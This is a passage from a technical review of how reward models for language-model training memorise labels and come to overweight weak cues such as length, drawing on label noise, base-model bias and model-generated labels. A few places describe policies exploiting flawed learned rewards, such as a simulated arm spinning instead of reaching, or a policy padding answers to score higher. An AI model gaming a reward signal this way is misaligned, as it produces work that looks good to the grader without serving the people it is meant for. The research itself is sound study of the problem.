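*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) tested memorisation directly on two datasets. In PRISM, about 1,400 people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100, which gave 57,900 preference pairs. The answers to each opening message came from up to four of 21 language models. In Community Alignment, people chose the best of four answers, all from a single Llama model. The study used an English-language portion with 770 people and 137,000 pairs.

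For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets. Each pair was in the training data of 20 reward models and absent from that of the other five. They then measured how much training on a pair changed the average probability that the reward models gave to the user's choice:

memorisation = P(user's choice wins | pair in training) − P(user's choice wins | pair held out)

If reward models trained on a pair give the chosen answer a probability of 0.9 and models not trained on it give 0.4, the pair's memorisation score is 0.5. The researchers held out whole users rather than single pairs to avoid leaking information about a user's taste. The models trained on a pair had therefore also trained on that user's other pairs, so the score may partly reflect what they learned about the user.

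To find out which pairs had high scores, Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 features of each response, including length, emotion and politeness. They added information from the datasets, such as which language model wrote the response. They then trained a small network to predict the reward models' results from these features. The table shows how much three groups of features affected the network's predictions on average, in either direction.

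| Feature group | PRISM, trained on pair | PRISM, pair held out | Community, trained on pair | Community, pair held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Strength of user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | n/a | n/a |

Length and complexity mattered about twice as much for held-out pairs as for training pairs. The reward models predicted held-out pairs well when the user had chosen the longer or more complex answer, and badly when the user had chosen the shorter or simpler one. Training on a pair reduced this difference, so the pairs where the user had chosen the shorter or simpler answer had the highest memorisation scores. A separate analysis, which didn't start from a list of features, tentatively supports this for PRISM. It found that the chosen answers in the most memorised pairs were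 often brief, sometimes a single word. Bayat and colleagues' model similarly applied a simple rule to new examples and memorised the exceptions.

But a perfect learner that memorised its training data would show some of the same pattern. Suppose it has learned only that longer answers win 56% of the time. For a held-out pair, it gives the user's choice a probability of 0.56 if that answer is longer and 0.44 if it is shorter. If training on the pairs raises both probabilities to 0.9, the memorisation scores are the increases, 0.34 and 0.46. The pair in which the user chose the shorter answer has the higher score, even though the learner gives length exactly the right weight. To detect excess weight, the researchers would need to check whether the probabilities the reward models gave to longer held-out answers matched how often those answers won.

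The strength of a user's preference had the opposite pattern. Reward models that had trained on a pair predicted the user's choice much better when the preference was strong, while models that hadn't trained on it improved much less. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models needlessly memorise easy pairs, when an ideal one would reserve memorisation for close calls. Another possible explanation is that a pair that was easy for the user was hard for the reward model. A user may strongly prefer an answer because it is correct, and a reward model that can't check correctness would have to memorise that choice. For PRISM, the training loss also took the strength of each preference into account, so part of the result comes from the method. The loss for Community did not, but the researchers had to infer preference strength there from how different users chose between the same answers.

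In PRISM, the language model that wrote an answer was the most important factor. The reward models never saw the language models' names, so they must have picked up on differences in style or content. They predicted held-out pairs especially badly when the user had chosen an answer from a model that the reward models usually scored low. Training on those pairs recovered much of the lost accuracy. Some of this reliance is justified, because some language models do write better answers, and the reward models ranked the 21 language models much as the users did. But someone who prefers an answer from a generally weaker model may have a good reason, and a judge that relies on the writing model's style could miss it.

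These findings are associations and don't show that any feature caused the reward models' behaviour. The reward models had only 1 billion parameters, although a less extensive check with a 3-billion-parameter version gave similar results. The researchers used low-rank fine-tuning, which trained only about 2% as many parameters as the full model contains and tends to reduce memorisation. But they made three passes through the data to study memorisation. The reward models predicted held-out pairs best after one pass, and stopping there would probably have reduced memorisation. Each held-out figure is an average over only five reward models, so the scores for individual pairs are noisy.

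### Why held-out accuracy can still look good

Developers usually check a reward model on pairs that it didn't train on. This reveals some of the damage from memorisation but may not reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut usually works as well on those pairs as it did in training. Puli and colleagues' linear model was right on about 90% of new examples that fitted the shortcut and 30% of those that didn't. On new data with the same mix of the two as the training data, it would be right about 84% of the time. That looks good unless the developer knows that 100% is possible, and nobody knows the best possible accuracy for human preferences.

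Two judges can also be equally accurate overall when only one of them relies on length, like the fact-counting judges in the first section. Measuring accuracy separately on the pairs the longer answer won and the pairs the shorter answer won can reveal a difference that the overall figure does not show. In this invented example, the longer answer wins 56% of the test pairs.

| | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won | Overall accuracy | Picks the longer answer |
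|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 75% | 45% | 62% | 66% |
| Judge B | 62% | 62% | 62% | 51% |

The gap between groups can be even larger in real classifiers. Bayat and colleagues report that an ordinary network identified hair colour correctly in 95.6% of CelebA's photographs, but in only 47.2% of photographs from the worst combination of hair colour and gender. For toxic comments, accuracy was 83.1% overall and 69.5% for the worst group.

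Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models matched 65% of held-out labels on PRISM and 72% on Community after one pass through the training data. Two more passes of memorisation lowered these figures only slightly, to 63% and 69%. The held-out users in PRISM had rated answers from the same 21 language models as the training users, so what a reward model learned about those models' styles could also raise its test accuracy. To find out how much of its accuracy came from those styles, researchers would have to keep every answer by some of the models out of training.

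## What do scarce and noisy labels do to a weak cue?

When labels are scarce, a learner tends to give weak cues too much weight, and the excess shrinks as the data grows. Random labelling errors change a perfect learner's scores but not which answer it prefers, while errors that favour longer answers teach a reward model the same preference, however many labels it gets. Most of the evidence comes from calculations, image classifiers and simulated robots. No published experiment seems to vary the noise in preference labels and measure how much a judge then relies on length.

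### Weak features in small samples

A cue can look useful by chance. Among 256 cues unrelated to quality, about seven will favour the preferred answer in at least 60 of 100 preference pairs. With 1,000 pairs, even one cue favouring it in at least 600 would be very surprising.

Leino and colleagues studied weak features in synthetic data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong feature that pointed towards it, and up to several hundred weak features all pointed towards class 1. Every feature's average differed by 1 between the classes, but the strong features had a variance of 1 and the weak ones, in the main test, a variance of 10. A strong feature alone predicts the right class 69% of the time, while a weak one with a variance of 10 does so 56% of the time, about as often as the longer answer wins in human preference data.

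Logistic regression adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. In one experiment, logistic regression models trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples gave weak features larger weights than the optimal classifier did. The excess was larger for weaker features and shrank as the number of examples grew.

The training method probably contributes to this. Gradient descent adjusts a model's coefficients in small steps, and the first step changes each one in proportion to the gap between its feature's class averages. That gap was 1 for every feature, so on average the first step gives weak and strong features equal weight. The optimal coefficient is the gap divided by the variance, which gives a weak feature only a tenth of a strong one's weight. The weak features therefore have too much influence until training corrects the weights. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, the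 weak features' wide spread makes them highly available.

A comparison of training methods supports this explanation. When Leino and colleagues fitted logistic regression with L-BFGS, which usually gets closer to the best fit, the bias was weaker and appeared in fewer settings. Another kind of linear classifier showed the usual bias when trained with gradient descent but little with a different method. More data also means more steps in each pass, so some of the benefit of extra data may come from longer training.

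Leino and colleagues were mainly concerned about a side effect in which the classifiers put too many examples in class 1. In a version with 1,000 weak features, the classifier chose class 1 about 74% of the time. Their accuracy figure implies that almost all its mistakes were class 0 examples that it put in class 1, as a misplaced cutoff would produce. Reward models have no such cutoff, because only the difference between two scores counts. But the excess weight on the weak features may carry over to judges.

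This excess can reduce accuracy. On the prostate dataset, deleting the least influential features raised accuracy from 53% to 90%, although the gains on most other datasets were much smaller.

Public preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of pairs, so scarcity is unlikely to distort the weight of a common cue such as length. But even a large dataset can contain little evidence about a rare cue. If only 100 of 80,000 pairs differ in some unusual format, a few chance wins could teach a reward model to prefer it. In one experiment, adding about 100 pairs was enough to teach a reward model to favour lists, though the list won in every added pair.

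### When theory predicts amplification

Whether limited data exaggerates a bias also depends on the size of the model and the length of training. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, 2024) derive this for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients. They pass the inputs through a random projection whose width stands in for the number of parameters in a neural network.

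Their data comes from two groups, and they define bias as the gap between the groups' average errors. They compare the gap when each group has its own model with the gap when both share one:

amplification = gap with a shared model / gap with separate models

If separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14, and a shared model has errors of 0.10 and 0.18, the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.08 and the amplification is 2. An amplification below 1 means that sharing a model narrows the gap.

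| Setting | Effect on the gap between groups |
|---|---|
| More parameters than examples, long training | Usually widens it, most of all when there are about as many features as examples |
| Fewer parameters than examples, long training | Usually narrows it |
| Short training or a strong penalty on coefficients | Leaves it about the same |
| Two similar groups, one with much noisier labels | Narrows it |

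The gap can widen even when the groups are the same size and no feature is misleading. In a related case that is closer to the problem of weak cues, some features vary only in the minority group, and that group's error can then stay higher than the majority's even in very large models.

Subramonian and colleagues tested the case in the last row of the table with images of red and green digits, flipping 5% of the labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. A network trained on both colors did about equally well on each, because what it learned from the cleaner red labels also applied to green digits. Similarly, clean labels on one kind of prompt might help a reward model judge another kind.

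The theory applies to judges only by analogy, because it is about differences in error between groups, not the weight of a cue. It usually predicts amplification when a model has far more parameters than training pairs, as reward models typically do. But developers often train reward models for a single pass over the data, which is closer to the short training that leaves the gap about the same.

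### Random errors

Suppose raters flip a random share e of the labels. An answer that should win with probability p then wins with probability

p′ = (1 − 2e)p + e

The table shows what this does to the log-odds that a perfect learner would fit. The figures are illustrations, not measurements.

| | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large quality gap | 4.00 | 2.05 | 1.05 |
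| Moderate quality gap | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| Small quality gap | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Longer answer, equal quality | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

With correct labels, the large quality gap counts 20 times as much as length. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces this to 13 times, which raises the relative weight of length by about half. Flips reduce the weight of strong evidence most because no answer can win more than 90% of the time, which limits the log-odds to 2.20. Relative to the small quality gap, the weight of length rises by only 3%.

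A perfect learner still picks the same answers, because a probability above one half stays above one half. The change in scores matters when a policy trains on them, because extra length now offsets a larger loss in quality. This effect depends on how the judge combines cues. If the score is a weighted sum and the cues follow a joint normal distribution, random flips shrink every weight by the same factor, so the relative weight of length does not change.

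Flipped labels also make scarcity worse, because each pair carries less information. If a fraction e of the labels is flipped, a learner needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs to measure a weak cue's effect with the same relative precision. That is 1.6 times as many with 10% of labels flipped and four times as many with 25%.

Wrong labels also give a network more to memorise, which can tip it towards a shortcut. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse a linear classifier with more weights than training examples. One set of features always gives the correct label, and a shortcut gives it a share γ of the time. A share η of the n labels then flips. A classifier that uses the right features has to memorise the flipped examples, while one that uses the shortcut has to memorise every example whose label contradicts the shortcut. The difference is n(1 − γ)(1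 − 2η) examples. Let A be the sum of squared weights that the right features need, B the sum that the shortcut needs and C the average cost of memorising an example. Training tends to find the solution with the smallest total, which favours the shortcut if

A − B ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

If a shortcut is right on 99% of 1,000 examples, a classifier that relies on it has to memorise ten more examples than one that uses the right features. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the difference falls to five. In a simulation of this setup, the classifier was almost perfect on the examples where the shortcut fails when the labels were correct, but it got worse on them as label noise increased. The noise did less harm when the classifier had more data.

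Length is a much weaker shortcut. If it matched 56% of the correct labels in 80,000 pairs, a model relying on it would have to memorise 35,200 more pairs than one relying on a perfect feature. If a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, the difference would still be 17,600 pairs. Random noise is therefore much less likely to make a model favour length over the perfect feature in this way.

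Results on real images are less clear. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on the worst-affected group from 81.5% to 64.6% on one version of Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 61.4% on another. Some of that drop may be unrelated to the background, since wrong labels make it harder to learn anything. Qiao and Low suspect the problem is milder in practice, partly because pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorise less.

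*Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that label noise made a classifier less biased, but it used new random errors for every training batch, so the network could not memorise them. The finding may not apply to preference datasets, where a wrong label stays the same from one pass to the next.

### How often raters err

Label error rates of 10% to 20% are realistic. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on almost 80% of 300 pairs. If every rater errs independently and equally often on every pair, that implies an error rate of about 11%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, which implies an error rate of 20% by the same calculation. They were more consistent when their first preference had been strong (73.9%) than when it had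 been slight (58.6%). Both samples are small, and the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared new labels with ones that people had already verified. People working without help from a language model matched the verified labels 81% of the time in one comparison and 76% in another.

Disagreement between raters is a less direct measure of error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after leaving out pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences. They showed that most of these disagreements involve taste or an ambiguous prompt.

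Automated estimates vary even more. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels likely to be wrong. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The highest figures are hard to believe as rates of random error, because flipping 47.8% of labels at random would shrink any cue's correlation with the labels by about 96%.

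Cleanlab also relies on a model's predictions, and a model that overweights length will assign a low probability to a shorter answer winning, even when the label is correct. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about methods that look for high-loss examples, since wrong labels and correct exceptions to a shortcut both produce a high loss. Removing low-probability labels could therefore remove some of the best evidence against the cue.

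### Errors that favour the longer answer

Errors in real labels may also lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same material twice. On a 100-point scale, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

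Raters who can't tell which answer is better might similarly fall back on length. Suppose the longer answer is better in exactly half of all pairs and raters judge 80% of pairs correctly. In the other 20%, they have no idea which is better and choose the longer one four times out of five. The longer answer then wins

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 56%

of the pairs. This is an invented example, but the result is close to the rates in WebGPT and Chatbot Arena.

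A perfect learner that could recognise the difficult pairs would give length a log-odds advantage of 1.39 in those pairs and none in the rest. A learner that couldn't recognise them would spread part of that preference over all pairs, including those the raters had judged correctly. Both would rely on length more than careful raters would want, though not more than is justified for predicting the labels. Collecting more labels from the same raters would not reduce this reliance.

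A slight bias in the labels is enough to affect a reward model's scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives an example in which the raters' condition moves the chance of preferring an answer from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits these labels exactly scores that answer 0.12 higher than the alternative. If the shift recurs across many prompts of one kind, the policy can learn to exploit it.

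The effect of label errors depends on which examples are mislabeled, because a wrong label can turn an exception to a cue into support for it. In the Waterbirds dataset, a water bird shown on land contradicts the background cue, but it supports the cue if it is mislabeled as a land bird. Jo and colleagues mislabeled only such exceptions and tested a method that tries to correct labels using similar images. As the share of wrong labels among the exceptions rose from 10% to 60%, accuracy on the worst-affected group fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. Ordinary training may respond differently, but once most exceptions have the wrong label, the background predicts their labels better than the bird does.

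Evidence that raters fall back on length is limited. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions tended to be longer, even when they were not better on the measures most relevant to safety. Raters may have found safety hard to judge and used length instead, or the longer answers may have been more useful in other ways.

### When the judge detects quality imperfectly

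Length can also gain weight when every label is correct, if the judge detects quality imperfectly. Let Q be the difference in quality between two answers and L the difference in length, each scaled to have a variance of 1, with a correlation of ρ between them. People care only about Q. The judge can't measure Q directly and instead detects P, which is Q plus random noise with variance v. The best linear prediction of Q from P and L uses these weights:

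weight on perceived quality = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + v − ρ²)

weight on length = ρv / (1 + v − ρ²)

The next table sets ρ to 0.3, an arbitrary value chosen for illustration.

| Variance of the noise (v) | Weight on perceived quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

When the noise has the same variance as quality itself, length gets a weight of 0.16 although it has no effect on people's choices. In the last row, length even gets the larger weight per unit. (Perceived quality still moves the prediction more overall, because it varies more widely than length.)

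This judge is a continuous version of the earlier one that misses half of the differences in facts. Like that one, it has no excess reliance on length, although padding an answer would still raise the answer's score.

Noise in the judge's perception of quality also affects the weights differently from noise in the labels. Adding random error to the quality labels the judge has to predict would leave the weights in the table unchanged, so cleaner or more numerous labels would not lower the weight on length. That weight would fall only if the judge detected quality better.

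### Robots that learn from comparisons

Noisy labels and missing information both seriously harmed reward learning in experiments with simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used tasks such as reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. They generated good and bad movements by adding random actions to a skilled policy, then used a formula for the true reward to label which of two movements was better. They trained a small neural network to learn a reward from up to 52,326 of these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model, and then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

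The approach often failed even with perfect labels. The table shows the results with the largest dataset.

| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

This is partly because training a policy on the learned reward produces movements unlike those in the comparisons, such as an arm that spins instead of reaching.

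Tien and colleagues then simulated four kinds of imperfect rater:

- A stochastic rater chooses with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model, so most errors occur when two movements are almost equally good.
- A mistaken rater flips 10% of the labels at random.
- A skipping rater gives no label when both movements are bad.
- A short-sighted rater gives less weight to the early part of a movement.

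Accuracy on new pairs stayed high, but the policies became much worse. With the stochastic and skipping raters, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

The result for the stochastic rater is the most surprising. Only 2.7% to 2.9% of its labels were wrong, and its errors followed the same model that the network was fitting. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards in the feeding task, where 0 means equivalent. On movements like those in the training comparisons, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 compared with 0.165). On movements that came up during policy training, it was further away (0.164 compared with 0.130). A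 test on pairs like the training comparisons would therefore have favoured the reward that was less accurate during policy training.

In Tien and colleagues' experiments, larger datasets seemed to make the policies worse when the labels were noisy, even though the share of wrong labels hardly changed. More data helped in Qiao and Low's simulation, but the two studies measured different things. Qiao and Low tested classifiers on new examples from known groups, while Tien and colleagues let a policy search for movements that scored well. Noise also did more harm in the latter experiments when the network received irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, which gave it more opportunities to pick up misleading correlations.

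Another experiment removed information about the food from the reward network's inputs. Successful feeding with the learned reward fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same limited inputs, so only the learned reward needed the missing information. Without it, the network had given more weight to the spoon's distance from the mouth, which is relevant to feeding, but also to an irrelevant joint angle and two irrelevant parts of the robot's action.

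As in the calculation about perceived quality, weight moved from a missing feature to others that correlated with it. Here the fault was also visible on ordinary movements. The learned reward's distance from the true one was 0.684 without the food information and 0.165 with it.

These results are weaker evidence about how much weight a judge gives to a weak cue, because the networks were small and had no pretraining, and the noise experiments mainly measured the policies' behaviour.

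### Experiments on language judges

The closest experiments on language models either don't study a learned judge or don't measure its reliance on a weak cue. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on increasingly random labels. When half of the labels were random, making about a quarter of all labels wrong, average accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%. This fits the calculation above, in which random flips leave a perfect learner's verdicts unchanged. But these figures do not show how much the reward model relied on length.

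*One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) tied the noise to length by adding pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one, then measured the length of the policy's answers. Longer answers could reflect the labels, the training method or both, so this measurement does not show how much weight a separate judge would give to length.

A direct test would start with reliable labels and make two copies, each with the same number of labels flipped. In one copy, researchers would flip labels at random. In the other, they would flip only pairs that the shorter answer had won. They would then train a reward model on each copy and use counterfactual pairs to measure how much it relies on length. If random flips alone increased that reliance beyond what a perfect learner would show, noise would be a cause of excess reliance even when it doesn't bias the labels toward longer answers.

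Scarcity and noise are unlikely to explain why reward models trained on the Skywork data favour padding. With 80,000 pairs, chance would typically shift the longer answer's win rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Randomly flipped labels cannot create a preference that is missing from the correct labels, and length gains weight as a stand-in for quality only if the two are correlated. Raters who fell back on length would have given longer answers a clear advantage in the labels. The sample of Skywork pairs showed hardly any such advantage, though one could be hidden if raters penalised padding whenever they noticed it.

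## Can the preference come from somewhere other than human labels?

At least some preferences can come from other sources. Reward models trained on identical labels can end up with different preferences because they started from different language models. The labels themselves may not be human either. People supplied only about 9% of the Skywork labels, and most of the rest came from another reward model. No experiment has yet traced the preference for padding to either source, but both possibilities weaken the claim that reward models exaggerate human taste.

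### What a reward model takes from its base model

Developers make a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model. The reward model inherits the base model's internal representation of text, which could make some qualities easier for it to use than others. It doesn't inherit any scores, because the layer that produces them starts with random weights.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models, including the four in the five-cue study. Six were built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. The researchers looked at how each model scored one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model had scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference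 data, had scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

They measured such differences with a dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success") and communion (relationships, such as "friends"). Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed in 27 versions that asked for the worst thing, so the models were not just ranking familiar words higher.

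The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If both groups are normally distributed, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap considerably. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

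The base models' own word probabilities showed the same pattern, even before instruction tuning. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues treated one as if it were the other after training on a hidden reward. In the standard theory of RLHF, that reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, multiplied by a constant, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it:

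score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability of giving an answer and q is Llama's. An answer with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 scores 0.48. An answer with p at a trillionth and q at a millionth scores almost zero, although the ratio between them is far larger.

Among 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest. The lowest was the pair of asterisks that opens bold text, which the small Gemma model was more likely to begin with. That difference nearly vanished with two larger Gemma models. Base models can therefore differ in formatting as well as values, but the study didn't test whether reward models inherit the formatting difference.

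### Does preference training remove the difference?

The ten public reward models differ in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical settings and data. On the roughly 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback, the gap largely disappeared only at about 100,000 pairs. The choice of collection made little difference.

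More data did not always close the gap. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and it still differed from the Llama one after 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models trained with a method called GRM, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs. But GRM deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, which may also preserve its biases.

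Because the labels and settings were the same, the labels alone can't explain these differences. The labels may have contained little evidence about the test answers, which were single words, while the average Skywork response is 527 tokens long. Christian and colleagues also updated only a small set of added weights, which probably preserves more of the base model than full training would. They had no human answers for comparison, so they couldn't tell which reward model was closer to people's preferences.

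Swapping base models also can't reveal a bias they all share. If Llama, Gemma and Qwen all led to a preference for padded text, the reward models built on them would agree in overrating it.

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test for formatting. Their base model often used lists and bold text in its answers. When they removed both formats from the preference data, the reward model showed no preference for lists and at most a slight one for bold, so the base model's habit of writing lists did not carry over into scoring.

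### What LLM judges can and cannot show

The LLM judges in the five-cue study, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, were not fitted to the Skywork preference labels, yet they favoured vague and sycophantic answers more than people did. Such a bias can therefore arise without those labels. This doesn't show that pretraining is responsible, because these models also had preference training, and their biases could come from labels that people or other models supplied for it.

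A better test would use a language model without preference training, but such models often follow judging instructions poorly. *RLHF Workflow*, by Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), includes a partial substitute. They prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama to judge the pairs in Chat Hard, the RewardBench section of deliberately misleading comparisons. It was right 44.3% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. After they trained the same model as a reward model on public preference data, it was right 65.1% of the time. This training reduced the errors, so at least some of them did not come from the public labels. However, Meta had already given this Llama preference training, and some mistakes may reflect trouble with the judging task itself.

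The instructions matter too. The table compares the average length of preferred and rejected answers in three datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 192 words | 160 words | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4, overall preference | 325 words | 239 words | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, separate criteria | 198 words | 175 words | 13% |

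GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these criteria reduced the influence of format on its ratings. The comparison is rough because the datasets contain different answers, but GPT-4's choices can evidently be either more or less associated with length than people's.

### Who labelled the Skywork data?

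The Skywork collection combines several public datasets. Every row of the table except the last is based on *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024).

| Part | Pairs | Share | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | 72.6% | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | Mainly GPT-4, plus a fixed rule |

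The five-cue study used a later version with about 5,000 fewer Magpie pairs, which raises the human share to about 9.4%.

According to *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 labelled the responses in the WildGuardMix training set, although Liu and colleagues list the labels as human. People checked a sample of 500 and agreed with GPT-4 on 82% to 95% of items, depending on the question. Human annotators did label the test set, but Liu and colleagues didn't use it. To make preference pairs, Liu and colleagues used a rule that ranks a refusal above an answer if the request is harmful and below it if the request is harmless. They then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their own reward model already ranked correctly.

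For Magpie, a Llama model wrote five answers to each prompt, and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Pairing the extremes strengthens the effect of any bias in the scores. If scores and length followed a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.1, the longer answer would win about 53% of randomly chosen pairs, but about 57% of pairs that match the highest-scoring of five answers with the lowest-scoring.

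ArmoRM learned largely from models. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built it on an earlier reward model by Dong and colleagues and trained it to predict ratings on 19 scales (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). Of about 585,000 rated examples, 240,000 came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and 35,000 from HelpSteer, which people rated. A preference of GPT-4's could therefore pass to ArmoRM, then into the Skywork labels, and then into a new reward model.

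Length is a less likely candidate for this route. Wang and colleagues subtracted a verbosity penalty from each rating scale so that its correlation with predicted verbosity on UltraFeedback was zero. That may be why longer answers had hardly any advantage in the Skywork sample. It also makes the preference for padding harder to blame on the labels. If better answers tend to be longer, a score that rises with quality but is uncorrelated with length must penalise length when quality is equal. (The correction may work less well on the Magpie prompts.)

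Bold text is a better candidate than lists. In Zhang and colleagues' test pairs, ArmoRM chose the bold version 98% of the time and chose the list version 50.5% of the time. Llama's lists often have bold headings, so a preference for bold could have helped structured answers win in the Skywork labels.

Other public datasets also depend heavily on models. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels in Preference 700K, a widely used collection. Dong and colleagues explain that open-source developers usually can't afford human feedback, so they use a reward model instead. The newer *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained on 26 million pairs that language models curated with human guidance.

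### What this does to the claim of exaggeration

So few of the Skywork labels come from people that the figures Bharadwaj and colleagues treat as human preferences mostly reflect labels from other models. For example, structured answers beat unstructured ones in 65.5% of the pairs that compare the two. If those pairs are spread evenly across the collection, the structured answer must have won between 62% and 72% of the model-labelled ones, whatever people chose in the rest.

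Crowd workers did choose padding and jargon less often than the reward models did. But this gap doesn't show that training exaggerated human taste, since the reward models may have reproduced preferences that were already in model-made labels. Two of the four reward models are GRMs, which apparently also trained on about 632,000 other pairs, so a sample of Skywork labels doesn't fully describe what they learned from.

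Singhal and colleagues' reward model for WebGPT is better evidence because people supplied its labels, yet it still relied too much on length. That reliance can't have come from labels made by models, but it might have come from the base model.

### How to separate the two sources

Liu and colleagues trained reward models on two base models with three sets of data. The table shows their accuracy on Chat Hard.

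| Training data | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Gemma, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| Skywork before filtering (378,000 pairs) | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Skywork after filtering (about 80,000 pairs) | 87.3% | 91.4% |

Changing the data from Preference 700K to the filtered Skywork set raised accuracy by about 20 points, while changing the base model shifted it by 3 to 4 points. Christian and colleagues found the reverse for agency and communion, where the base model mattered and the choice of dataset hardly did. One likely reason is that the Skywork data includes OffsetBias, whose rejected answers look good but contain errors, so it directly trains the skill that Chat Hard tests. Preference data probably contains much less information about how to rank agency against communion, such as whether freedom is greater than love.

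Accuracy on misleading pairs doesn't directly measure reliance on a cue, and the datasets differ in their answers as well as their labels. A proper test would use the same pairs with three sets of labels, from people, GPT-4 and ArmoRM. Researchers would train reward models based on Llama, Gemma and Qwen with each set, repeat each of the nine combinations several times, and measure reliance on the cue using counterfactual pairs that the same human labellers had also judged.

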